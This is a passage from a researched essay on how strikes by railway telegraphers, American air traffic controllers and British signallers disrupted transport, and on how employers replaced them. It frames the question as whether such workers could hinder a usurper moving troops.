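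The law held back a strike for almost five years. The union made its demand in December 1957. The company said that it had no duty to bargain over the demand and asked the courts to forbid a strike. In April 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that the demand was a proper subject for bargaining and that federal law barred the permanent injunction the company wanted. After more talks, another emergency board recommended in June 1962 that the union withdraw its demand. The telegraphers walked out on 30 August.

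The whole railway shut down. The National Mediation Board (1963), the federal agency that handles railway disputes, judged it the most serious interruption to interstate commerce in the year to June 1963. On 17 September, when the railway had been shut for 19 days, Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram to Management and Labor Leaders*, said there was no longer any justification for the stoppage and proposed binding arbitration of the few points still in dispute. He asked for an answer by noon the next day. An agreement to reopen the railway came only on 28 September.

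### Did the other crafts stay out?

Most of the workers left idle by the strike were not telegraphers. Nolan (1963), in *Analysis of Work Stoppages, 1962*, the Labor Department's yearly survey of strikes, reports about 15,000 idle workers on the North Western. If 1,139 telegraphers were 7.3% of the workforce, the railway had about 15,600 employees, so almost all of them were idle. Nolan's total covers everyone the strike left idle, without separating workers who refused to cross a picket line from those the company sent home because they had no work.

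Both probably happened. The railway had hardly any CTC, so it needed telegraphers to deliver orders on its single-track lines and towermen to set the routes at many junctions. Their absence alone would have stopped much of the traffic, but not necessarily all of it. On double track with block signals, where each track carries trains in one direction, American railways could run trains by signals without written orders. Managers could presumably have worked a few important towers and kept some trains moving around Chicago if the crews had come to work. The shutdown was complete for 30 days, which suggests that the crews did not come or that the company saw no point in asking them.

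Railway workers commonly refused to cross picket lines. When tugboat crews at eleven Eastern railways struck in the same period over the size of crews on 47 boats, many members of the big railway unions would not cross their picket lines, according to TIME's *Labor Tug of War*. The custom survived in 1988, when other unions honoured a Teamsters' picket line and shut down a commuter railway outside New York, as the Los Angeles Times' *Rail Strikes Strand Commuters in New York, Chicago* reported. These cases don't prove what happened on the North Western in 1962, but its engineers and conductors probably behaved similarly.

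If the train crews did stay out, part of the telegraphers' strength did not depend on their work. A small group can stop a railway if train crews respect its pickets, even when its own work is dispensable, as the tugboat crews' was to most trains. CTC can replace a telegrapher without making an engineer willing to drive past the telegrapher's picket. The telegraphers lost this power only when too few of them were left to picket, or when the crews stopped respecting their pickets.

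How long such a strike could last depended on how hard the employer tried to replace the strikers. In another dispute of the time, flight engineers, a skilled craft on which every flight depended, struck against Eastern Air Lines on 23 June 1962 and idled about 17,000 people. Nolan notes that the airline was flying normally again by mid-September, about twelve weeks later, because some engineers had returned and it had trained other staff to do the job.

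In January 1963, eleven unions, including the telegraphers, signal maintainers and track workers, walked out together on the Florida East Coast Railway. Five months later, the National Mediation Board recorded that the strike was still on but the company was running a limited service. The railway was much smaller than the North Western, with one main line down the Florida coast, which must have made it easier to staff. It is perhaps the more worrying precedent of the two, because a limited service would be enough for troop trains, although a usurper could not wait as long as Eastern did.

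### What the arbitrators decided

The arbitration panel had three members: Ben Heineman, the railway's chairman; George Leighty, the union's president; and Sylvester Garrett, a Pittsburgh lawyer who had the deciding vote. After less than a week, they ruled on 8 October 1962 that the company had to give the union 90 days' notice before abolishing a position and discuss the decision with it, but could then go ahead even if the union still objected.

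The telegraphers got some compensation. The company had to guarantee 40 hours' pay a week to the extra staff who filled in where needed, but it could decide how many to keep. According to TIME, dismissed telegraphers would receive 60% of their annual earnings for up to five years. Heineman had already eliminated 600 telegraphers and planned to keep all but 70 of the remaining thousand. The magazine expected the ruling to matter more elsewhere, since the union had made the same demand on 33 other railways.

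The telegraphers stopped a railway in nine states for a month but failed to win the veto over job cuts they had struck for. Emergency Board No. 147 had argued that a veto would preserve useless jobs and hold back efficiency in an industry that was losing traffic to trucks. It wanted the company to cushion the people affected and proceed with the changes. This was a reasonable way to settle an industrial dispute, and neither board had cause to ask what other purpose a scattered workforce might serve. Ninety days' notice does not stop an employer who is planning years ahead. A usurper who arrives later does not have to abolish the telegraphers' jobs, because employers have already done so for other reasons.

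### From division offices to national centres

Telegraphers eventually disappeared from lines without CTC as well. From the 1980s, railways replaced train orders with permissions that a dispatcher reads to the train crew by radio. A crew member writes the permission down and reads it back, as a telegrapher used to, and the train can then proceed to the place specified in the permission. This method needs no motors on the points and no staff at the station, so it suits lines with too little traffic to justify the cost of CTC.

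Once dispatchers could reach every signal by data link and every crew by radio, their location no longer mattered much. Railways closed their division offices, such as the small one at Fostoria, and moved the dispatchers into control centres. Union Pacific directs its network of about 32,000 miles mainly from Omaha. BNSF, the other major railway in the western states, directs its network from Fort Worth, CSX from Jacksonville, and Norfolk Southern from Atlanta. Software now sets many of the routes and suggests which train should wait.

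The large railways probably employ between 2,000 and 3,000 dispatchers, around half of Sperry's 5,400. The national network has also shrunk by almost half, so dispatchers have not become much scarcer per mile. The other 59,600 of Sperry's 65,000 jobs have nearly all gone. If 2,500 dispatchers each work five shifts a week, they can fill about 600 desks around the clock, before allowing for holidays and sickness. So perhaps 500 or 600 people at a time now do the work that 65,000 did in shifts, and a large share of them work in four buildings.

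A railway needs far fewer substitutes for dispatchers than it did for telegraphers, but each one has more to learn. A desk can cover hundreds of miles, and a substitute has to know which sidings are long enough for which trains, where the steep climbs are, and which crews are close to their legal limit on hours. A former dispatcher from another part of the network might keep a few trains moving safely on the first day, but would probably need some weeks to handle normal traffic.

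Striking dispatchers would also find it harder to reach train crews than the North Western's telegraphers did. The telegraphers worked at stations and junctions all along the line, where crews could hardly miss a picket. A picket outside a control centre in Omaha is more than a thousand miles from an engineer starting work in Los Angeles. To get the crews' support, dispatchers would have to send pickets to the yards or rely on the crews' own unions to pass on the message.

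## American air traffic control: the 1981 strike and the shutdowns since

Air traffic controllers do roughly the same job for aircraft that dispatchers do for trains. In August 1981, about two-thirds of America's controllers went on strike. The government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and had most airline flights running again within weeks. The strike is one of the best tests of whether an employer can replace skilled control-room workers at short notice.

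The controllers work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in airport towers, in approach facilities that handle the airspace around large cities, and in en route centres (22 today) that direct aircraft over the long stretches between those areas. Each controller watches one block of airspace on radar and gives pilots instructions by radio. An airliner needs permission to depart and to change its height or route. But controllers have no equivalent of railway points, so a pilot can physically fly without permission.

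### Who walked out and who stepped in

The controllers' union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), had supported Ronald Reagan for president in 1980. In June 1981 its leaders accepted a pay rise of up to 11%, according to the ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*, but the members rejected the deal and voted to strike. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz list the controllers' complaints as stress from growing traffic, faulty equipment and autocratic managers. One striker told Business Week that few of them would have walked out over money.

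Striking against the federal government had been a crime since 1955, punishable by up to a year in prison. When the controllers walked out on 3 August, Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, and on 5 August he began dismissing those who had not.

Counts of the strikers differ. History.com's *Reagan fires 11,359 air traffic controllers* puts the number at almost 13,000. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, gives about 11,400 of 17,272 controllers in *Air Traffic Control System*, its special investigation that August and September. According to Wikipedia's *1981 Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization strike*, about 1,300 strikers kept their jobs, so the higher figure may be for the first day and the lower one for after the deadline.

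About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not struck and 900 military controllers replaced the strikers, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*. These 5,900 people were about a third of the old workforce. PATCO had thought the strike could work if every member joined, and the 2,000 controllers who stayed at work were about a third of the staff who defeated it.

### How a third of the staff handled three-quarters of the flights

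The FAA told airlines to cut their scheduled flights at major airports by half during peak hours, and it planned to close nearly 60 small towers. Officials gave some flights priority over others. Airlines stationed crews at their hubs to cover flights that would otherwise have had no pilots.

Accounts differ on how many flights operated in the first days of the strike. *This Day in Labor History August 3 1981* (2012), a post on the left-leaning blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, and *The 1981 US Air Traffic Controllers Strike*, an entry in the collaborative online encyclopedia h2g2, both report that about half of flights operated. The ABA Journal reports that traffic was back to 75% of normal within two days. The NTSB's figures are more reliable but cover the following weeks, when capacity was between 75% and 83% of the airlines' pre-strike schedules. Those percentages exclude private pilots, who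 faced tighter limits.

The replacements were reportedly ready to work 60 hours a week. If all 5,900 did so, they worked about 350,000 hours a week, compared with 690,000 for 17,272 people working 40 hours each. They would then have handled roughly four-fifths of the usual airline traffic in about half the usual hours of work. Flight rationing probably explains much of the difference. An employer has to staff a control room for its busiest hour, so cutting flights at the peak saves more labour than spreading the same cut over the day. The FAA had also believed before the strike that it had more controllers than it needed, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

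Lawyers, Guns & Money also credits automation. Computers already labelled aircraft on the radar screens and passed flight plans between facilities, which must have helped tired people keep up. But the computers did not keep aircraft apart, and each block of open airspace still needed a qualified person.

The FAA and the airlines had drawn up detailed contingency plans long before the strike, and the supervisors were former controllers who already worked in the same buildings. Britain's railways similarly keep contingency signallers to cover strikes. Past strikes had given PATCO's members little reason to expect permanent replacement. Wikipedia cites an estimate by the labour historian Joseph McCartin, who wrote *Collision Course* (2011), a history of the strike, that employers had previously replaced strikers permanently in about one in every 70 or 80 major stoppages.

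The controllers also lacked the support that the North Western's telegraphers apparently had in 1962. Airline pilots kept flying, and their union's president vouched publicly for the safety of the system. If the pilots had stopped work too, the 5,900 replacements would have had hardly any aircraft to direct. Aircraft mechanics also crossed the picket lines. Canadian controllers refused to handle American flights for about two days, which badly disrupted traffic over the North Atlantic, but they went back under pressure from their own government.

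### Nine years to rebuild

The FAA began hiring on 17 August 1981, but new controllers needed years of training, much of it on the airspace they would handle. GAO puts the workforce at 16,200 before the strike (the NTSB's higher total perhaps includes some other staff) and at about 12,500 in September 1985. It reached 15,000, the level Congress had ordered, by July 1987, according to GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987). By then controllers were handling considerably more traffic than the larger workforce had before the strike.

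These totals include trainees. GAO's *Limited Success Rebuilding Staff and Finalizing Aging Aircraft Plan* records that in September 1990, nine years after the strike, the FAA had 10,800 controllers qualified for every position in their area, about 2,400 fewer than before the strike.

Safety probably suffered in the meantime. In 1986 GAO recommended that the FAA restrict traffic until it had enough fully qualified staff and less overtime. Its consultant, the Flight Safety Foundation, had judged the system safe soon after the strike but now found that it no longer provided the same level of safety.

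Rehiring the strikers would have been the quickest way to get qualified people, but over 60% of the controllers, supervisors and other staff who answered a GAO survey opposed taking any of them back, as did 85% of the managers at the largest facilities. Workers who replace strikers may have their own reasons to oppose rehiring them. The ban on rehiring lasted until 1993.

A government can evidently keep traffic moving in the short term by using up its supervisors, overtime and safety margin, and rebuild later. That suits a usurper, but 5,000 of the 5,900 replacements were civilians carrying out an elected president's orders against an illegal strike. After a coup, many of them might think the strikers were the ones obeying the law. The 900 military controllers made up about 15% of the replacement labour, and alone could have handled roughly an eighth of normal airline traffic. That would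 ruin the airlines, but a usurper might need only a few dozen transport flights.

### Ten controllers in January 2019

Most controllers have to keep working without pay when Congress fails to fund the government. They did so for five weeks during the shutdown that began on 22 December 2018, while President Trump demanded $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. On the morning of 25 January 2019, about ten controllers were absent from two en route centres, in Virginia and Florida. The FAA briefly stopped flights into New York's LaGuardia airport, and delays spread to Newark and Philadelphia. That afternoon Trump agreed to reopen the government without money for the wall.

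Ten people were fewer than one in a thousand of the country's controllers, but they mattered because controllers can work only the airspace they have qualified on. The FAA therefore could not fill a gap in Virginia with somebody from Denver. When a centre is short of people, managers slow traffic to a rate the remaining controllers can handle safely, and aircraft that arrive late then leave late on their next flights.

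Trump's position was already weak when the ten controllers were absent. On the 24th, six Republican senators had voted for the Democrats' bill to reopen the government. On the 25th, about 800,000 federal employees missed a second paycheck, and polls showed that more people blamed Trump than the Democrats. The absences probably determined the day on which Trump gave way, and may have shortened the shutdown by a week. They probably would not have had the same effect in the first week.

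The controllers' union, which replaced PATCO in 1987, said it did not condone coordinated action. The absent controllers may simply have been sick or exhausted, or may have needed to earn money elsewhere. In either case, the government had no strike to declare illegal and nobody to dismiss within 48 hours. Russian telegraphists who delayed Kornilov's orders had similar protection.

In 1981 Reagan at first accepted the loss of about half of all flights, while in 2019 a morning of delays in the Northeast was politically embarrassing. A usurper with troops in the streets would presumably tolerate widespread delays.

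### The flight cuts of November 2025

The next long shutdown began on 1 October 2025, when Senate Democrats withheld their votes to press for an extension of health insurance subsidies. As growing numbers of unpaid controllers stayed away, the FAA ordered airlines to cut 4% of their flights at 40 busy airports from 7 November and planned to raise the cut to 10% a week later. On 8 November, its facilities reported a record 81 staffing shortages that affected traffic. The next day, enough members of the Democratic caucus broke with their party to advance a funding bill. The shutdown ended on 12 November, when the cut stood at 6%.

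As before, the absences came just before the settlement, and there were other pressures to settle. Food aid for about 42 million people had been interrupted since the start of the month, and in late October the largest union of federal employees had called for an end to the shutdown. The FAA also had some choice over how many flights to cut and when. It cited safety data, while some Democrats suspected that the administration wanted to pressure them.

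The president gave way in the 2019 shutdown, and his opponents did in the 2025 one. Both times the controllers wanted to be paid, and their absence pushed whichever side was closer to yielding to give in. To stop a seizure of power, they would have to attach a demand to their absence, as PATCO did in 1981, and they would then lose the protection of appearing to be ill.

### The grounding of 13 November 2026

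A fault in the FAA's communications network stopped more flights than the 1981 strikers did, though only for an afternoon. The network carries radar pictures and radio calls between remote sites and control rooms. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the account that the FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress. In October a technician from the contractor L3Harris failed to install new equipment at El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician returned on 13 November, did not realise that the fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line that flooded the network with signals.

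Radar feeds and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres, according to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The FAA halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site at Amarillo, Texas, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The ground stop was the longest nationwide since the attacks of September 2001, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). It disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

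The companies involved disagree about who is to blame. L3Harris describes an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer of the new device says it worked as the installer had configured it. Several other large organisations had outages the same week, but the government said there was "zero" indication of a link or of an attack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press, 2026).

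The fault began at a remote radio site and reached 17 control rooms because they shared a network. Having 22 centres in different states protects the system against a fire or a walkout at one of them, but not against a failure in something they all use. Contractors' technicians therefore have positional power that hardly anybody had noticed, and their mistakes have disrupted flights before. Hanson recalls that a technician misconfigured a router in 2009 and delayed 820 flights. In January 2023 contract workers deleted files from the system that sends safety notices to pilots, which also led to a nationwide stop.

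In August 1981 about half of flights still operated with two-thirds of the controllers gone, whereas in November 2026 almost no airliner could leave even though the controllers were at work. But engineers fixed the problem in under five hours by isolating two sites, without having to persuade or replace anyone.

Some radar and radio also kept working during the grounding, and military, police and life-saving flights continued. A fault or strike that grounds the airlines may therefore do little to stop troops who travel by air. Kornilov's trains could not get past missing rails, but a military transport plane needs only a crew, fuel and two usable runways, and military controllers can guide it for much of the way.

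### What the new systems do

The modernisation programme, called the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, mostly replaces old equipment. Some facilities still use floppy disks and paper slips. Congress approved $12.5 billion for the programme in 2025 and the administration wants another $50.1 billion, according to *FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* (Skinner, 2026). The money is for fibre-optic lines, new towers and a new software platform, among other things. These upgrades do not replace controllers, and the FAA has increased its hiring every year since 2021.

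The FAA's main AI tool, SMART, plans traffic but does not control aircraft. The FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract to build it (Pope, 2026, *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system*). SMART combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion and bad weather, and it recommends changes to schedules and routes, preferably before the aircraft leave the gate. The FAA started using it over Washington on 21 September 2026 and was extending it to all 22 centres by mid-November. In those first weeks it helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes each, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). That is three or four flights a day, out of more than 40,000 nationwide.

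After the grounding, the FAA pointed out that SMART does not feed into the system controllers use to direct aircraft. As of late 2026, people still decide whether to adopt its recommendations. Controllers clear each aircraft to take off, climb, turn and land, and keep it away from the others. Officials decided to halt departures on 13 November and judged when it was safe to resume.

A planning tool could still weaken a strike without replacing any controllers. The FAA got through August 1981 by choosing which flights would operate and spreading them over the day, and SMART could probably do that faster and with fewer wasted slots than planners did then. The FAA would still need thousands of qualified controllers to talk to pilots, and it may have fewer to spare. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites GAO figures showing that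 the agency had 13,164 controllers at the end of September 2025. That was about 6% fewer than ten years earlier, while traffic had grown by about 10%.

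## British signallers: fewer signal boxes and the strikes of 2022 and 2023

In June 2022 most of Britain's signallers went on strike, along with many guards and station staff. Managers and other stand-ins worked some of the signals, and about a fifth of passenger trains ran. Signallers struck on 16 full days between then and January 2023. On other days, only drivers or only the train companies' staff struck. Comparing train services on these days gives an unusually good idea of what each group can stop and how far an employer can replace it.

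### From 10,000 signal boxes to 12 control centres

Britain had about 10,000 signal boxes a century ago and just over 800 in 2011, according to RailStaff's *Network Rail plans signal consolidation*. That year Network Rail announced that it would close nearly all of them and run the whole network from 14 control centres, which it calls rail operating centres. It later settled on 12. Railnews' *4,000 jobs to go in Network Rail signalling revolution* (2011) describes a £1.1 billion project lasting more than two decades. The Didcot centre would control the Great Western lines from London to Penzance, and the York centre the East Coast Main Line throughout England. The signalling workforce would fall by about two-thirds, to 2,000 according to Railnews or 1,700 according to RailStaff. Network Rail hoped to avoid redundancies because so many signallers were close to retirement.

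Signal boxes closed roughly on schedule at first. Network Rail (2016) told Parliament that the number had fallen from about 850 to about 680 in five years, or 34 a year. At that pace about 340 would be left at the end of 2026, though the pace may well have slowed. But RailStaff's retirement figures imply that there were about 5,000 signallers in 2011, and The Independent's *All the trains running during nationwide rail strike* gives the same number for 2022. The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the big reduction in jobs had clearly not happened by the time of the strikes.

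Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave and sickness, so 5,000 signallers can fill about 1,000 posts. Network Rail has roughly 10,000 miles of route, or 10 miles per post. With 2,000 signallers the average would be 25 miles. The actual distance varies widely, since a desk in a control centre can cover a long stretch of plain main line but only a mile or two around a large station. Network Rail sets no maximum number of level crossings per signaller and assesses the workload case by case.

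Network Rail is also installing in-cab signalling on the southern part of the East Coast Main Line. A computer radios each train permission to proceed, a screen in the cab shows the driver how far and how fast the train may go, and the equipment brakes the train if the driver exceeds either limit. The railway can then remove the trackside signals, which leaves maintainers less to repair. But a signaller still oversees the routes and a driver still drives, so the system doesn't reduce the number of people who must be at work for trains to run. The system may also make drivers harder to replace, because a stand-in needs training on the new equipment.

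### What ran on strike days

Three unions took part in the disputes over pay, job security and working practices. The RMT represents signallers, maintenance workers and many train company staff, including some drivers. ASLEF represents most drivers, and the smaller TSSA has members in control centres and offices. In the RMT's May 2022 ballot, 71% of members voted and 89% of those supported a strike, according to the Transport Committee's *Minimum service levels for rail* (2023).

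The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail regulator, estimated how many fewer trains the railway planned on each strike day than on a normal day. The table combines figures from ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2022) and later editions.

| Who was on strike | Days | Cut in trains planned |
|---|---|---|
| RMT members at Network Rail and train companies | 15 days, June 2022 to January 2023 | 78% to 81% |
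| The same, plus drivers | 1 October 2022 | 87% |
| RMT members at train companies only | 13 May and 2 June 2023 | 48% and 49% |
| Drivers, at a varying number of companies | 8 days, July 2022 to June 2023 | 32% to 75% |
| Drivers, at two to four companies a day | 6 days, January to March 2024 | 10% to 27% |

When the signallers were on strike, the train service was cut by 80%, and trains ran on only about half the network, from around 7.30 a.m. to 6.30 p.m. Guards and other train company staff were striking on the same days, so the signallers caused only part of the cut. Network Rail settled with the RMT in March 2023, and when the train companies' staff struck alone that spring, about half of all trains ran. Adding Network Rail's staff therefore reduced the service from about 50% of normal to 20%.

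Scotland comes closer to showing the effect of a strike by signallers alone. ScotRail's staff were not part of the national strike, but in June 2022 only about one in ten of its trains ran. Modern Railways' *RMT and ASLEF announce strike dates* attributes the disruption in areas where no ballot had been held to the absence of signallers. Transport for Wales also had no dispute of its own. On 4 January 2023 it ran 14% of its services and ScotRail ran 19%, according to figures an MP read to the Transport Committee. Both countries had a lot of old signalling, so a signallers' strike would probably cause less disruption around London.

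The strikes also reduced service on days without strikes. On the days between strikes in June 2022, the railway planned about 25% fewer trains than usual. Rail Technology Magazine's *Delays to be expected despite no industrial action* explains that signallers had not worked overnight, so trains left their depots late the next morning. The RMT called off a strike planned for 5 November 2022, but too late to restore the timetable. ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2023) puts the cut in trains that day at 73%.

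### How binary is a signallers' strike?

These figures provide a test of the contrast Jake Kelly of Network Rail drew between train crew and signallers. He said train crew are roughly one to one with trains, while the signallers' side is "binary". In May 2023 he gave the Transport Committee the example of the line from London to Birmingham, which cannot open unless every signaller along it is available.

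The drivers' strikes fit Kelly's description well. In early 2024 ASLEF called out drivers at a few companies at a time. The five strike days from 30 January to 5 February, which together covered 15 companies, cut the number of trains planned by 27%, 12%, 16%, 13% and 10%. These cuts add up to 78%, close to the 75% cut on 5 January 2023, when drivers across the country struck together. The comparison is imperfect because one of the days was a Saturday and the companies involved had changed somewhat, but each group of drivers evidently stopped its own trains and few others.

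Within a single company, though, a drivers' strike was nearly all or nothing. On 1 February 2023 about 40% of trains ran nationally, but the Transport Committee's report shows that six companies ran their full service and eight ran no trains at all. So many drivers belonged to ASLEF that most of the companies where it called a strike had almost no drivers left to work. Each train still needed a driver, so these companies ran almost no trains.

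During the strikes, trains on the routes that stayed open seem to have run at only about half their usual frequency. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that a route with signallers runs a full service and a route without them shuts. Suppose the open half of the network normally carries 60% of all trains, and two-thirds of those run between 7.30 a.m. and 6.30 p.m., when those routes were open. A full service on them would then have been 40% of normal traffic, about twice what actually ran.

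The shortage of guards explains part of this, but the stand-in signallers could also handle only a limited number of trains. Jamie Burles, managing director of Greater Anglia, told the Committee that Network Rail could signal only so many trains on its lines and divided that capacity among several companies. Greater Anglia's share was about 12% of its usual service. When the RMT struck only at Greater Anglia, the company could run several times as many trains. Andrew Haines, Network Rail's chief executive, had said before the first strike that it would be unfair to ask stand-ins to handle a full timetable on their first day back.

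Kelly was therefore right about the minimum needed to open a route, but the number of trains it can then carry depends on the signallers' skill. For troop trains the minimum probably matters more. Britain normally runs over 18,000 passenger trains a day, so even a fifth of that is more than 3,600, and an army could do a lot with 40. Network Rail also showed that it could give some trains priority, as it did for important freight such as fuel for the Drax power station and for aircraft at Heathrow.

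### The people who replaced the signallers

Network Rail drew its contingency signallers from its own staff. Rail Business Daily (2022) reported on the day of the first strike that they were managers, former signallers who had moved to other jobs, and staff trained specifically to cover emergencies. None belonged to the RMT, and the company had asked each one whether they would cross a picket line. There were enough for one 12-hour shift a day. Opening and closing took half an hour each, which left 11 hours for trains.

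Network Rail's *Rail strike day timetables outlined as passengers urged to plan ahead* mentions "thousands" of back-up staff but does not give the number of signallers among them. As a rough estimate, if the network has about 1,000 signalling posts, the half that stayed open had perhaps 500, each needing one person for a single shift. Strikes rarely fell on more than two days in a row, so the same people could work all of them with a day's rest in between. Some 500 or 600 stand-ins could therefore have covered the strike days, in place of the 5,000 signallers who normally staff the network around the clock.

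Network Rail had gained some experience of finding stand-in signallers during the pandemic. In 2020 it asked retired signallers, and those who had moved to other railway jobs, to cover for colleagues who fell ill. More than 200 people in Wales and the west of England volunteered. According to Rail UK's *Signaller training school opened in just four weeks*, Network Rail converted a disused depot in Newport to retrain them. The regulator's chief executive, John Larkinson, told the Committee that during the pandemic the industry had also worked out the minimum number of staff it needed.

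ORR's *Principles for Contingency Staff* (2022), a guide for inspectors, says stand-ins must meet the same medical, psychological, and drug and alcohol standards as the people they replace. It ranks stand-ins by experience, from those currently qualified in the job to those who have never done safety-critical work, and recommends putting the more experienced on the more complex desks. It suggests training them for as long as regular staff, but only in the tasks they will perform, and allows employers to limit the area they have to know. A manager who learns one desk and runs a reduced timetable on it can probably qualify much sooner than a signaller who must handle everything.

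The stand-ins ran the reduced timetable reliably. From July 2022, they worked on 12 days when drivers were not also on strike, and on 10 of those days, same-day cancellations stayed below 5% of that timetable. The cut to the normal timetable hardly changed, from 81% on the first strike day in June 2022 to 80% on the last in January 2023, so not many strikers can have returned to work, and Network Rail did not find a way to run many more trains. Anthony Smith of the passengers' watchdog Transport Focus thought that the industry had surprised itself by how much it could run, but that tired managers could not keep it up for long.

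The stand-ins also made mistakes. *Asleep at the wheel?*, an article making the RMT's case, reports that, according to logs from the Three Bridges control centre, south of London, stand-ins at several desks sent trains the wrong way. The regulator acknowledged "numerous problems" there, and local managers accepted that there was room for improvement. On another line, a misunderstanding between Network Rail managers led a train to pass a red signal by more than 2,000 metres. The regulator considered this a low risk, and the union strongly disagreed. Interlocking prevents a stand-in from setting conflicting routes, but a stand-in can still choose the wrong route, or give a driver the wrong instruction when the equipment is out of use.

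Drivers were much harder to replace. In an RMT strike on 4 January 2023, all 22 companies the government examined ran some trains. When drivers struck, many companies ran none, because too few other people could drive. Greater Anglia ran about 11% of its trains by using the managers who supervised drivers. Union agreements ruled this out at some other companies. A signaller could stop far more trains than a driver could, but was easier to replace. This difference partly explains why rail strikes prompt calls for driverless trains.

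### Did concentration weaken the strike?

The routes that stayed open were mostly main lines, many of which Network Rail already ran from large centres. Burles said the control centre at Romford directed Greater Anglia's main lines, while its rural lines used older signalling that needed many more people, scattered across the region. Cornwall and large parts of Wales and northern Scotland, where old signal boxes were still common, had few trains or none. Network Rail had a limited number of stand-ins and could open far more railway by sending them to Romford than to country signal boxes.

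But the main lines also have the most passengers, so Network Rail would have wanted to open them first regardless of where their signallers worked. Some closures are hard to blame on old signalling. Stoke-on-Trent is on a main line controlled from a large centre, but it lost its trains because there were not enough signallers to open every route to Manchester. The lines north and west of Inverness also shut, although a single centre in the city controls them by radio. Both passenger numbers and the number of signallers a route needed evidently mattered.

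An earlier strike suggests that concentrating signalling in fewer boxes made little difference to how many trains ran during a strike. In the summer of 1994, signal workers struck repeatedly against Railtrack, the company that then owned the tracks. The Independent reported that Railtrack was confident of running at least one train in four with the staff it had. It kept trains running partly by pressing supervisors and managers into working in signal boxes. One supervisor, who had never worked in a box, told The Independent that managers had threatened suspension for refusing. Britain had many more signal boxes then than in 2022, when about one train in five ran during the strikes. Guards were at work in 1994, which made it easier to run trains, but ScotRail's staff were also at work in January 2023, and the company still ran only 19% of its trains.

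Concentrating signalling in fewer boxes therefore probably affected which routes ran more than how many trains ran. It still seriously reduces the leverage of anyone hoping to stop an army. A usurper would need a through route between two large cities far more than a branch line in Cornwall, and a few people in one building can now open such a through route.

A usurper might not do as well as Network Rail did, for two reasons. British unions have to give two weeks' notice of a strike, so Network Rail knew when it would need its stand-ins and could plan a timetable around them. Signallers who walked out on the morning of a coup would give no notice, and at a large centre they could close several main lines within minutes. The stand-ins were also working under a lawful government, like the civilians who replaced America's air traffic controllers in 1981, and some would probably refuse to work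 for a usurper.

### A law to keep signallers at work

The Conservative government responded to the strikes with the Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act, which became law in July 2023. It let ministers set minimum service levels for strikes in six sectors, including transport. An employer could then send the union a work notice, normally at least seven days ahead, naming the people who had to come in. It could name no more people than it reasonably needed. A union that did not take reasonable steps to make its members comply could be sued, and workers who ignored a notice lost their protection against dismissal.

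The rules for railways, which took effect that December, treated train company staff and signallers differently. If a train company's staff struck, it could require enough of them to work to run 40% of its timetable. If signallers struck, Network Rail could require enough of them to work to keep a list of priority routes open from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. This followed from Kelly's point, since calling in 40% of the signallers on a route would not open it.

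For the same reason, the law restricted signallers much more than drivers. Mick Lynch, the RMT's leader, told the Committee that even a 50% service would mean "conscripting all of the signallers". A TSSA official argued that some groups would in effect never be able to strike again. Burles said that running 40% of Greater Anglia's trains might need 90% of the region's signallers if those trains had to serve the rural lines as well. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government had not made a compelling case for the work notices or the loss of protection against dismissal.

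Other critics doubted the law would work. The head of the industry's safety body warned that more people might call in sick rather than be seen to break a strike, and Burles replied that employers might then have to name extra workers as cover. Larkinson thought high sickness absence could be especially difficult to manage in control centres. Scotland's First Minister promised never to issue a work notice. Ministers said similar laws were common in Europe, but the head of a hospitality trade body told the Committee that her counterparts there rarely needed them, because employers and unions usually agreed on a minimum service first.

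No railway employer ever issued a work notice. LNER, which runs trains on the East Coast Main Line, considered issuing one in January 2024. ASLEF announced five more days of strikes there, LNER dropped the idea, and the union cancelled the extra days. The last national rail strike was in spring 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Strike action* (2026). A Labour government took office that July, and Parliament repealed the law in December 2025.

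A usurper would not need such a law to find the signallers, because each control centre's duty roster lists their names. Soldiers could fetch a few dozen people from their homes far more easily than the thousands who once worked in signal boxes. But the soldiers could not check a signaller's work, just as Kornilov's officers could not check a telegraphist's, and a troop train might well end up on the wrong line, as trains did by accident at Three Bridges.

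## Driverless metros on strike days: Paris and London's Docklands

When Britain's train drivers struck, many companies ran no trains, because hardly anyone else knew how to drive them. Driverless metro lines in Paris are largely immune to that kind of strike. When unions across France called a day of strikes for 18 September 2025, RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro, forecast normal service on its three driverless lines and deep cuts on the other thirteen. But strikes had completely closed London's Docklands Light Railway, which also has no drivers, on two days the week before, and strikes have shut driverless lines in Lyon too.

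### How a driverless metro runs

Most Paris metro trains drive themselves between stations, with a driver on board to operate the doors and start the train (GoA2). Only lines 3bis, 7bis and 10 are entirely manual, according to *The automation of a metro line in 8 questions*, a guide from the regional transport authority, Île-de-France Mobilités. Going fully driverless (GoA4) therefore mainly requires another way to do the driver's work at stations and in emergencies.

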